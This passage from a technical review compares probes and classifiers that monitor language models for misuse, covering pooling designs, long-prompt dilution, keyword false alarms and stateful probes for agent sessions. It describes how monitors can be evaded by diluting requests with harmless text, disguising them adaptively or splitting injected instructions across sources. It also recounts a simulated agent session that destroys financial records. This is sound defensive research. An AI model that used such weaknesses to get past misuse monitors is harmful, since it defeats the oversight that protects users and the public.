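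Anthropic now also has Claude assess each conversation after every reply, a method similar to the suffix probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction to the conversation, and the model writes a brief verdict, whereas the suffix probe reads the model's activations. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

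On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. It flagged 94% of those with high priority for human review. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The method classifies a conversation after the reply, so it can't stop that reply, but the result can influence what happens next.

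If the pieces are in separate conversations, neither attention nor a suffix can join them, because no activation depends on more than one conversation. The monitor has to compare records from different requests instead. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public test of such a service for business customers in November 2026. The service looks for misuse spread over many requests, and the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

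## Long inputs: Google's probes for Gemini

Even within one conversation, a harmful request can be hard to find if the input is long. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request may take up only a few hundred of them. Kramár and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on short prompts monitors prompts of this length.

### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

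The probes checked prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they closely resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming questions.

The training set contained about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short attacks or short harmless prompts. Only 41 were attacks spread over several messages, and none were long. In a separate experiment, adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory and the researchers had to load them in pieces.

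The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the harmless ones by surrounding real coding questions with related open-source code. In the attack prompts, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Each request stayed in one piece, so the test measured whether a probe could find a short passage, not whether it could connect scattered parts.

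The researchers chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts, minimising a weighted error that counted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. The same threshold had to work for prompts at least 90 times as long as the short attacks, which were all under 10,000 tokens.

### What each design does with a short passage

Suppose a 200-token harmful request scores +4 at every token, all other text scores −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. The request appears once in a 400-token prompt and once in a 900,000-token prompt.

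With mean pooling, the short prompt scores +1 and the long one −1.999, because the mean dilutes the request just as it diluted the burst in the earlier example. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this effect with pairs of statements that differed only at the last token. The difference between their mean-pooled activations was almost exactly the difference at the last token divided by the number of tokens. A probe fitted to statements of one length therefore had the wrong scale for statements of another length. On one dataset, it classified 66% of statements as true, compared with 55% without this length scaling.

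The exponential moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced partly to deal with long inputs, avoids this problem. If the newest score has a weight α of 0.5, a few tokens of the request move the average from −2 almost to +4, however long the prompt is. But a single stray token at +4 in harmless text raises it to +1, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

The attention probe in this study works like the one that McKenzie and colleagues tested, but it adds up the outputs of several heads, each with its own vector q to set the weights and v to score the tokens. The heads read y_t, the activation at token *t* after a small two-layer network has processed it. The weights in each head add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. If q·y is higher by a margin m at the request's k tokens than elsewhere, the request's share of the weight is

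k·e^m / (k·e^m + n − k)

With a margin of 5, the request gets 99.3% of the weight in the short prompt but only 3.2% in the long one, and the score of a single head falls from +3.96 to −1.81. The request would need a margin of about 8.4 to keep half the weight in the long prompt. Training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward a margin that large. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a similar result for attention inside language models, where the margin a token needs to stand out grows, in the worst case, with the logarithm of the text's length.

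Kramár and colleagues also derived a way to update an attention probe one token at a time, which makes the cause of the dilution easier to see:

A_t = A_{t−1} + β_t·(v_t − A_{t−1}), where β_t = exp(s_t) / Z_t

A_t is one head's average so far, v_t is the new token's value, s_t is its attention score, and Z_t is the sum of exp(s) over all tokens up to *t*. This is a moving average in which β takes the place of α. As Z grows, β shrinks, so a request near the end of a long prompt has little effect on the average. A request at the start has a large effect at first, but the text after it gradually cancels this out.

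MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted average with a maximum for each head:

z = Σ_h max_t (v_h·y_t)

Each head keeps only its highest value, so other tokens can't dilute the request. The heads can also take their values from different tokens. MultiMax can therefore detect "A and B" even if the language model never combined them, as can the network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on reasoning.

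The design that the researchers selected for further tests applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

z = max_t (Σ_j a_j·v_j / Σ_j a_j), with *j* running from t − 9 to t

This design combines an attention probe with the windowed maximum of McKenzie and colleagues. It rescales the attention weights within each window, so text outside a window doesn't affect that window's score. How well this protects against stray tokens depends on the attention weights. If a stray token at +4 has the same weight as its neighbours, its window scores −1.4. If its attention score is 5 higher than its neighbours', as the request's is, its window scores +3.66.

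The table summarises the example, using one head for each design that has several.

| Pooling | Request in 400 tokens | Request in 900,000 tokens | Stray token in 900,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.00 | −1.999 | −2.00 |
| Highest moving average | +4.00 | +4.00 | +1.00 |
| Attention | +3.96 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
| MultiMax | +4.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Best ten-token attention window | +4.00 | +4.00 | −1.40 or +3.66 |

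### How false alarms grow

Adding text to a prompt can raise a maximum but never lower it, so designs that take a maximum have more opportunities for false alarms in longer prompts. If each token independently has a probability p of causing one, the probability for a harmless text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the probability is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for a session of 100,000 and 59% for 900,000.

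Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. If false alarms always came in runs of 20, the same average rate per token would produce false alarms in only about 0.5% of 100,000-token sessions. A prompt's subject also affects the false-alarm rate throughout the prompt, since code for testing network security contains far more suspicious passages than code for a recipe website. The per-token rate could also rise with prompt length, because activations far into a very long prompt may be unlike any in the training data.

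### Results on long prompts

The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged and the share of attacks that it missed. Unless noted otherwise, the probes had no long prompts in their training data. The researchers searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best.

| Monitor | Short harmless, flagged | Long harmless, flagged | Long attacks, missed | Multi-turn attacks, missed |
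|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Best ten-token attention window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
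| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks but only 10% of the short ones, and it raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. This pattern is what the dilution argument predicts, but it contradicts the researchers' claim that attention weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs.

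The signal was still present in the activations. The windowed probe read the same layer, was also trained without long prompts, and caught 97% of the long attacks with few false alarms. So of the three conditions for detecting spread-out harm, only pooling failed. Attention pooling can work at this length if its training data includes long prompts, but the experiment that included them cost 22 times as much.

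The false-alarm rates show that real errors can be far from independent. If the short harmless prompts were under 10,000 tokens, as the short attacks were, the long ones were at least 90 times as long. Independent errors would then have raised the windowed probe's rate from 0.7% to at least 47%, but it rose only to 1.2%. Clustering of errors did not keep the rate low for every design. The rate for MultiMax with 20 heads rose from 1.1% to 82%, which is consistent with the 64% or more that independence would predict.

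Training also affected a probe's false alarm rate. A probe trained with attention pooling and switched to MultiMax only for testing flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for one trained with MultiMax from the start. This is probably because attention training hardly penalises a high value at a token with little weight. Switching to the maximum removes the weights, so those values can then cause false alarms. The moving-average probe has a similar mismatch between training and testing, since it trains with mean pooling.

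### How certain the differences are

The paper reports its main results without error margins. The percentages correspond to 812 long harmless prompts, 231 long attacks and 259 multi-turn attacks, although the appendix lists larger attack sets. Those counts give the windowed probe approximate 95% intervals of 0.7% to 2.3% for false alarms on long prompts, 1.5% to 6.1% for missed long attacks, and 21% to 32% for missed multi-turn attacks. The gap between 3% and 88% is too large to be sampling error, but the gap between the windowed probe's 3.0% and AlphaEvolve's 4.8% could easily be.

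Random starting values also add uncertainty. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest error on the validation prompts. They then resampled the runs to estimate how often one design would beat another on the overall weighted error. The windowed probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but beat AlphaEvolve's final design only 51% of the time.

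MultiMax also varied more between runs. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 7.6% for its median run and 5.4% for its selected run, compared with 2.7% and 2.6% for the windowed probe.

AlphaEvolve's results provide some separate support for using maxima. It started from an ordinary attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early winner was essentially MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, and the final design used both the highest and the lowest values across the text. But the search scored its candidates partly on long prompts, so its designs were developed with guidance that the others lacked.

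Taking the maximum helps less when training and test texts are similar. On public datasets covering subjects such as ethics and news, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly ahead of MultiMax at 0.979. Averages also did best in the tests by McKenzie and colleagues on high-stakes conversations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Maximum pooling did best for the social and governance topics, and the last token did best for the environmental one.

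### Attacks that develop over several messages

The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and gradually became openly malicious. Most of the probes found them much harder to detect than the long attacks. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks but 29% of the multi-turn ones, so training on long prompts was not enough to handle multi-turn attacks.

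The moving-average probe missed only 5.4% of these attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed probe flagged 11% of those conversations and MultiMax 3%, though these two rates are imprecise because there were only about 61 conversations. Still, the moving average clearly caught more attacks by flagging most conversations about security.

The difficulty may be partly due to the training set, which included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The study doesn't show whether more examples would have helped, or whether the evidence in the missed conversations was too weak at every token for these designs to detect.

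### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A language model can also miss an attack in a long prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models the researchers tried as text monitors, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. One possible reason is that its own attention is diluted. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that a model's attention weights also have to add up to 1, so any useful token gets less weight as the text grows. If the same dilution happens in the monitored model, that model may fail to combine distant pieces of a request.

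The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues combined it with their windowed probe in a cascade that has two thresholds, while Anthropic's has one. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and Flash decides the cases in between.

The cascade had its lowest error when the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash (one passage in the appendix gives 3%), and it did better than either the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, it still did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. A weaker monitor can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes and the weaker one is usually right when its score is extreme. The error margins are wide and mostly overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 8% comes from a test set with many attacks and difficult harmless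 prompts, and the share in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

Whether the probe alone beats the language models depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The paper says that a version of the windowed probe outperformed all of them, but in the main results its weighted error was 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With missed attacks given a fifth of that weight, the selected windowed probe beat both, with an error of 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. A single overall score can also hide an almost complete failure on one kind of input. Under the lower weight, the ordinary attention probe tied with Pro even though it missed 92% of the long attacks.

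None of these designs did much to stop adaptive attacks, in which an attacker changes the request to get past the monitor. The researchers had a language model disguise harmful requests and checked that the new versions still produced harmful answers. The windowed probe missed 42% of the disguised requests, Pro 34% and Flash 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite research arguing that significantly reducing the success rate of such attacks may be impossible.

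### What a maximum leaves out

Taking a maximum solves the problem with the long attacks, where a short passage was clearly harmful and nearly all the text around it was harmless. It doesn't help when every part of the harm is mild, as in the earlier example of scattered evidence, which both the maximum and the windowed average missed.

Having several heads helps MultiMax only when different parts of the input supply different kinds of evidence. MultiMax can add a strong sign of one kind to a strong sign of another, but within each head, repeated weak signs of the same kind count no more than the strongest one. A recurrent probe can learn to add up those weak signs.

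Lowering the threshold is even less practical at this length, because a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens is likely to contain at least one token that scores as high as the mild ones. Taking the maximum score can also lead a probe to respond to alarming words regardless of context.

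## Alarming words in harmless conversations

Vaccine researchers and people planning a biological attack use many of the same words, so a monitor that reacts to those words will flag the researchers too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions to Claude Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

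Some probes depend heavily on vocabulary. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words cut the AUROC of linear probes for malicious prompts from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes then ranked most malicious prompts below harmless ones, so the remaining words must have been associated with the wrong label. Wang, Wei and colleagues also found in controlled experiments in *False Sense of Security* that probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. The dependence isn't universal, since the high-stakes probes described earlier did far better than a word-count classifier.

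### Why pooling might be to blame

He and colleagues trace the problem to pooling. Softmax pooling gives a token scoring +4 about 400 times the weight of one scoring −2, and max pooling uses only the highest-scoring token. With either method, a few alarming words can decide the result for a long conversation.

He et al. argue that a shortage of harmless science in the training data doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because Cunningham, Wei et al. had already trained their probe on a lot of it and the probe still raised false alarms.

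In one example, a user writing a science-fiction novel asked for names of fictional diseases and mentioned "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with 16-token averaging and the softmax-weighted loss flagged the request. The word "novel" came more than 30 words before "Neo-Ebola", so the model already had the harmless context when it processed the name.

### Averaging the eight highest windows

The remedy keeps the linear probe and the 16-token windows but changes the training rule. It averages the K windows with the highest scores:

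z_seq = (1/K)·Σ z̄_t, summed over the K highest values of z̄_t

Here z̄_t is the average logit of the 16 tokens ending at position *t*, and K is 8. Training applies the usual loss to z_seq. He et al. reason that a harmful verdict now requires several windows with high average logits, while a harmless verdict requires low averages even in the most suspicious windows.

They also add a penalty for uneven scores. It gives each window a weight p_t, which is larger for higher scores, and measures how far the scores vary around their weighted average μ:

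p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

μ = Σ p_t·z̄_t / Σ p_t

V = Σ p_t·(z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

The full loss for one exchange is

L = ℓ(y, σ(z_seq)) + 0.01·(1 − y)·V

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange, which removes the penalty, and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose a harmless exchange has 84 windows at −2 and 16 at +4. V is then about 8.5 and adds 0.085 to a main loss of 4.02, so the penalty hardly matters while the probe is badly wrong. If training lowers the two groups to −6 and −3, the main loss falls to 0.049, but the penalty still adds 0.022. The penalty therefore has the most influence after the probe has learned to classify the exchange correctly, because the penalty continues to flatten the remaining peaks.

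He and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging neighbouring tokens to agree, but the formula does not depend on position, so shuffling the windows would leave V unchanged. V is also zero whenever all windows have the same score, even if that score is high.

In a harmful exchange, scores can be correctly uneven. A user may make a dangerous request at the start and ask for details much later, with ordinary text in between. Reducing V in such an exchange means lowering the scores of the harmful passages or raising those of the ordinary text, and either change makes the harm harder to find.

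### Results

The main measure is log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false-positive rates, as the tests of the suffix probe did. Guessing would score about 2. The table gives results for probes on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The first row is for the windowed attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini.

| Training rule | Chemical, Llama 3.1 | Chemical, Qwen3 | Chemical, Gemma 2 | Biological, Llama 3.1 | Biological, Qwen3 | Biological, Gemma 2 |
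|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention window | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 |
| 16-token averages, softmax-weighted loss | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Eight highest windows | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Same, penalty on harmless examples | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |
| Same, penalty on all examples | 80.95 | 74.69 | 76.95 | – | – | – |

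The chemical gains on Llama 3.1 are small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviations for 78.93, 80.96 and 81.68 are 1.06, 2.83 and 2.56. All three models improved, though, and the advantage persisted in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Applying the penalty to harmful examples as well cancelled its benefit on Llama 3.1 and made the other two models perform worse than with no penalty.

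The biological gains are much larger. He and colleagues report that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% compared with strong earlier probes. They also report a 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between 65.35 and 82.15. The recall gain may also be in percentage points, in which case the relative improvement would be larger than 35.55%.

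Most of the gain on biology came from the test set in which harmful and harmless conversations share a vocabulary. That set consists entirely of conversations about biology, some of them harmful, while the other pairs attacks with ordinary chat. On Qwen3, the new rule raised the score on the set with ordinary chat from 86.66 to 94.07. The averages in the table imply that it raised the score on the biology-only set from about 35 to 66.88.

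In the chemical tests, harmless conversations with alarming words were also harder to tell apart from attacks. The full method on Llama 3.1 scored 87.63 when the attacks were compared with random harmless chat, but 68.00 when the same attacks were compared with harmless chemistry questions from real users.

The probe had mixed results against language models fine-tuned as classifiers. On Llama 3.1, it nearly matched the classifier in biology, scoring 82.15 to the classifier's 82.40, but scored lower on general high-stakes conversations, 66.50 to 74.00. The paper also reports that the probe scored higher in chemistry, 76.33 to 66.39, but doesn't name the model. The probe has 262,000 trained parameters, and the classifier has about 90 million.

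The new probe also gained little over the older training rule on general conversations. He and colleagues report a gain of 0.3 to 1.1 points, but simple averages of their scores for the six datasets give differences of +0.6, +1.5 and −0.3 points on the three models. In the same averages, the new probe trails an ordinary attention probe by 2.4 to 4.4 points, although they report that it trails the best alternative by at most 1.4. They suggest that the results are weaker because the general datasets define high stakes loosely and contain conversations averaging about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons-related ones.

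### One spike can fill all eight windows

Under the new rule, a single token far enough from the ends of the text can raise all eight of the selected windows by itself. The formulas define a window ending at every token from the sixteenth onward, so such a token lies in 16 windows, and they select the eight highest without requiring any distance between them. Eight high windows may therefore provide no more evidence than one, contrary to the assumption behind the new rule.

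The new score equals the best window's score for a single stray token against a constant background, and for any run of up to nine high tokens, because at least eight windows contain the whole run. For the ten-token burst in the earlier example, the best window scores 1.75 and the top eight average 1.70. Adding a second identical burst elsewhere raises that average only to 1.75, so a separate piece of evidence barely changes the score.

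Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, less than 1% of a typical weapons-related exchange in these tests. One short passage can therefore satisfy the rule, unless the researchers' code spaces the windows in a way the paper doesn't mention. K = 16 did worse than K = 8 in tests by He and colleagues, but this doesn't settle whether one passage is enough, because a single token can also fall within 16 windows. A better test would require the chosen windows to be at least 16 tokens apart.

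The eight-window rule applies only in training. Once trained, the probe uses an exponential moving average that gives each new score a weight of 0.1. A single token at +4 raises this average from −2 to −1.4, whereas the weight of 0.5 in the Gemini tests would raise it to +1. Under both the old and the new training rules, results got steadily worse as He and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.7. This is better evidence for requiring sustained signals than the success of the eight-window rule, because the slower average actually needs several high tokens.

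### What else might explain the gains

The new rule may help because it relies on fewer tokens than the old one in some conversations, which is almost the opposite of the reason its designers give. Consider a harmful exchange with 20 windows scored at +4 and 2,980 ordinary windows at −2. The old rule, a softmax-weighted loss, gives the ordinary windows 27% of the total weight because there are so many of them, while the new rule gives them none. With only 280 ordinary windows, their share under the old rule falls to about 3%, so the two rules differ less on short conversations, where the measured gains were also small. No experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

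Results for the other probes also conflict with the idea that concentrating on a few tokens is the main problem. On Gemma 2, He and colleagues tested a mean-pooled probe, which weights every token equally, on the all-biology conversations, and it scored only 26.12. A softmax-pooled probe, the kind they criticise, scored 73.14, nearly the same as their own probe's 73.99.

In the chemical tests, the choice of activations mattered more than the training rule. Probes usually read the residual stream, but He and colleagues also tried the outputs of the attention layers and the multilayer perceptrons. On Llama 3.1, reading the perceptron outputs instead of the residual stream raised the score by 12 points, while changing the training rule to use the eight highest windows raised it by 2.

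Their test with alarming keywords suggests that part of the problem comes from training. They put 64 terms associated with biological weapons into harmless requests, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections, and kept 448 prompts that a language model rated clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biological tests. The new probe beat the older rule by 1.53 points of AUROC on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 on Qwen3, but wasn't the best on either model. The fine-tuned classifier's score dropped by a similar amount, even though it is a full language model and doesn't pool token scores from a probe.

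Training labels may also cause false alarms. If a whole conversation is labelled harmful, the probe is trained on its harmless opening as an example of harm. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, trained probes on synthetic conversations with separate labels for harmless turns, turns that begin to change direction, and openly adversarial turns. Replacing these with one label per conversation produced false-positive rates of 50% to 59%. Labelling each turn might therefore reduce false alarms without any change to pooling.

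### When a maximum works

The criticism of maximum pooling by He and colleagues seems to contradict the results from Gemini, where taking the maximum caught short attacks in very long prompts that averaging had diluted. The Gemini study also tested 149 harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks, such as questions about how a famous breach happened. MultiMax flagged 7 of them (4.7%), while the mean-pooled probe flagged 17 (11.4%). The two missed similar shares of short attacks, 15% and 14%. With so few false alarms, the exact difference is uncertain, but the result doesn't support the idea that taking a maximum necessarily makes a probe react to keywords.

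The two probes that Kramár and colleagues trained with an average but tested with a maximum did worst on these requests. They flagged 16.8% and 17.4% of them, probably because of the mismatch between training and testing described earlier. Training with a maximum avoids that mismatch, but a probe can learn from it to ignore alarming words only if the harmless examples contain them. Kramár and colleagues list such requests among their training data.

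A similar mismatch probably explains why maximum pooling lowered AUROC in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by as much as 0.10 on truthfulness.

In comparisons on other tasks, no single rule worked best. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested the detection of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, and found that maximum pooling beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. One false detail can make an answer wrong, so the monitor should respond to a strong local signal. On texts of at most 512 tokens, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that the last token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 domains. The maximum scored 0.067 lower, and the mean over all tokens scored 0.099 lower.

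A maximum therefore suits cases where one passage is enough to establish harm and the probe has learned to give similar harmless passages low scores. He and colleagues' diagnosis applies when the probe has not learned to do this. Their results show how much this matters. On Llama 3.1, the windowed attention probe design scored 93.41 when the harmless examples were ordinary chat and 19.58 when they were conversations about biology.

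### Long discussions between experts

Requiring sustained evidence can't prevent false alarms when a harmless conversation produces sustained signs of harm. He et al. acknowledge that their probe still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, because these can produce steady activation patterns that resemble malicious planning. The penalty for uneven scores doesn't address this directly, since it is small whenever the scores are uniformly high.

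Most of the probes also flagged people asking how to progress in a game about spreading a virus. Nearly every sentence in such a conversation concerns infection, so the probe's scores have no isolated spike that smoothing could remove. The probe has to distinguish the game from a real plan at each token, which requires reading the activations more accurately. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent, which improved results on such pairs in a small pilot study.

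Another option is to change what the monitor looks for. Shen and colleagues (2026) try to find the earliest turn at which the next reply, combined with the earlier conversation, would be enough to enable harm. Under this definition, a long discussion of dangerous subjects need not trigger an alarm until a reply would supply what was missing.

He et al. tested only fixed sets of attacks. They warn that someone who knew how the probe worked could surround a request with harmless material to dilute the signal, or word the request so that the scores stay low and even. They also did not test prompt injection, in which the harmful instructions are in documents or tool results that the model reads. An attacker could divide these instructions among several sources so that no single source appears dangerous.

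## Hacking sessions that unfold over thousands of tokens

An AI agent can run dozens of commands in one session, and each may look like routine administration. In one simulated session, a user told an agent that it was helping to retire a billing system and asked it to check what it could reach. The user then asked it to overwrite the financial records so that nobody could recover them. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI ran a probe over the session. The probe did not flag the first request, but it flagged the second, the agent's reasoning, and the command that followed. The language model Kimi K3, given the same session as text, scored both harmful passages below its alarm thresholds.

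This probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, is stateful. Alfano and colleagues compared it with a stateless probe trained on the same sessions. Their study is therefore the most direct test of whether a monitor needs its own memory or can rely on the context the model has already encoded in each activation.

### How the probe stores evidence

The monitored model is Beam, Reflection AI's own model with 501 billion parameters. At each token, the probe reads 5,120 numbers from one layer and compresses them into 64. It uses these 64 numbers, x_t, to update a state of 128 numbers, s_t, which starts at zero in every session. The update follows a simplified recurrent network called minGRU, which in its basic form is

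s_t = (1 − g_t) ⊙ s_{t−1} + g_t ⊙ c_t, where g_t = σ(W_g x_t + b_g) and c_t = W_c x_t + b_c

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The candidate c_t contains the new values for the state from the current token, and the gate g_t, with values between 0 and 1, sets how much of each old value is replaced. The state s_t is a moving average like the ones in Anthropic's and Google's probes, except that the weight of a new token depends on the token and can differ for each of the 128 numbers. The probe's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in s_t plus a constant.

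A probe like this can catch the scattered evidence that the mean, the maximum and the window missed in the earlier worked example. Suppose one number in the state has a gate of 0.1 and a candidate of 1 at each mildly suspicious token, and a gate of 0 at every other token. One suspicious token raises the number from 0 to 0.1, and forty raise it to 1 − 0.9^40, or about 0.985, however far apart they are. Like MultiMax, the probe could also detect "A and B" without Beam, by recording A and B in separate numbers.

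Storing a value for a whole session requires a gate that is almost completely closed. If the gate is 0.001 at ordinary tokens, half of the value is gone after about 700 tokens. Keeping half of it for 19,000 tokens would require a gate of about 0.00004.

The memory adds little to the probe's size. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and roughly 94% of them are in the step that compresses the activation.

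### Sessions labelled piece by piece

The test set contains 6,282 traces, which are full session records that include the agent's tool calls and their results. About half come from deployment data, a third from a synthetic collection and the rest from outside suppliers. The median trace has about 19,000 tokens and the longest about 221,000. Of the 6,282 traces, 2,828 contain at least one harmful passage.

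A language model divided each trace into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. It then labelled each chunk by working through a fixed set of questions about what counts as cyber misuse, using only the conversation up to that point. When it was uncertain, it followed more than one path through the questions and labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same answer. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct.

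The test set has 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones, and the training set has more than a million labelled chunks. Training uses the softmax-weighted loss from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues within each chunk, but at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so the loss depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring tokens. In testing, a chunk's score is its highest token score.

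### With and without memory

The main measure is a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10%:

pAUROC = ½·[1 + (A − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005)]

Here A is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, for false-positive rates between 0 and 10%. The formula puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary AUROC.

To measure recall, Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 1% or 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set. The table gives the results for the six kinds of probe they trained and for Kimi K3.

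| Monitor | Chunks, partial AUROC | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Whole traces, partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (minGRU) | 0.884 | 65.0% | 93.1% | 0.950 |
| Recurrent (Mamba-2) | 0.878 | 67.5% | 93.3% | 0.947 |
| Local attention with recurrent memory | 0.875 | 69.3% | 94.2% | 0.949 |
| Full attention | 0.871 | 57.3% | 95.5% | 0.951 |
| Stateless | 0.835 | 50.3% | 83.3% | 0.939 |
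| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 43.4% | 88.4% | 0.930 |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 0.781 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 0.910 |

The recurrent probe was clearly better than the stateless one at finding harmful chunks. Size can't explain the difference, because the stateless probe needs nearly twice as much arithmetic per token. Poor tuning can't explain it either, because the researchers tried 108 combinations of settings for each design. Half of these combinations averaged the logits over four tokens, but the stateless probe that did best on the validation data used no averaging, so the recurrent probe's advantage probably comes from more than short-range smoothing.

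The gaps in recall slightly overstate the recurrent probe's advantage, because the thresholds give both probes the same false alarm rate per trace but not per chunk. At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and the stateless probe flagged 8.7%. The partial AUROC compares the probes at equal false alarm rates on chunks, and the recurrent probe still leads by 0.049, which is several times the standard errors.

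Memory could help by letting a probe raise its score after the first harmful passage and leave it high, but this can't account for most of the result. Although harmful chunks occur only in traces that contain harm, the published rates imply that about half of the harmless chunks come from those traces too. A probe that gave every chunk in those traces the same high score, and every other chunk a low one, would have a partial AUROC of only about 0.53.

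A test on single requests gives some evidence that the recurrent probe's advantage comes from earlier text in the session. Alfano and colleagues ran the probes on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests with no earlier session. The recurrent probe had a partial AUROC of 0.867 and the stateless one 0.866.

The stateless probe's score of 0.835 on chunks also reflects Beam's own processing of the session. The probe has no memory, yet it could often distinguish harmful from harmless steps within a session. Some of its success must come from steps that look harmful in isolation, but Beam's attention can also bring information about the session's purpose into the activation at a later command. In one trace from the deployment data, chosen to illustrate the contrast, the recurrent probe flagged all eight harmful chunks, while the stateless probe missed four, all later steps in which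 the agent was helping. Neither probe flagged any of the eight harmless chunks.

Training a probe to use memory also takes more data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent and stateless probes performed about equally well. The recurrent probe pulled ahead only as the training set grew, and it was still improving at a million chunks. A team with only a few thousand examples, like the one that trained Google's probes, might therefore gain little from a recurrent design.

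### Why whole traces hide the difference

On whole traces, the recurrent probe's partial AUROC was only 0.011 higher than the stateless probe's. A monitor catches a harmful trace if it flags any one chunk, and a harmful trace has nearly nine harmful chunks on average. The monitor can therefore miss the subtler steps and still catch the trace by flagging an obvious one. At the 1% setting, the stateless probe missed half of the harmful chunks but only a quarter of the harmful traces.

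Misses also tend to cluster. At the 5% setting, the recurrent probe missed 6.9% of harmful chunks and 5.9% of harmful traces. If its misses had been spread evenly, it would have caught at least one chunk in almost every trace with several harmful ones. It probably missed certain sessions from beginning to end, and more memory might not help with those.

Whether memory is worth having therefore depends on how the developer uses the alarms. A stateless probe is nearly as good as one with memory at selecting sessions for someone to review later. But to block a particular command, or to let the agent continue after it has refused, the monitor has to identify the harmful step, and the stateless probe is much further behind at that.

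### Memory that can't forget

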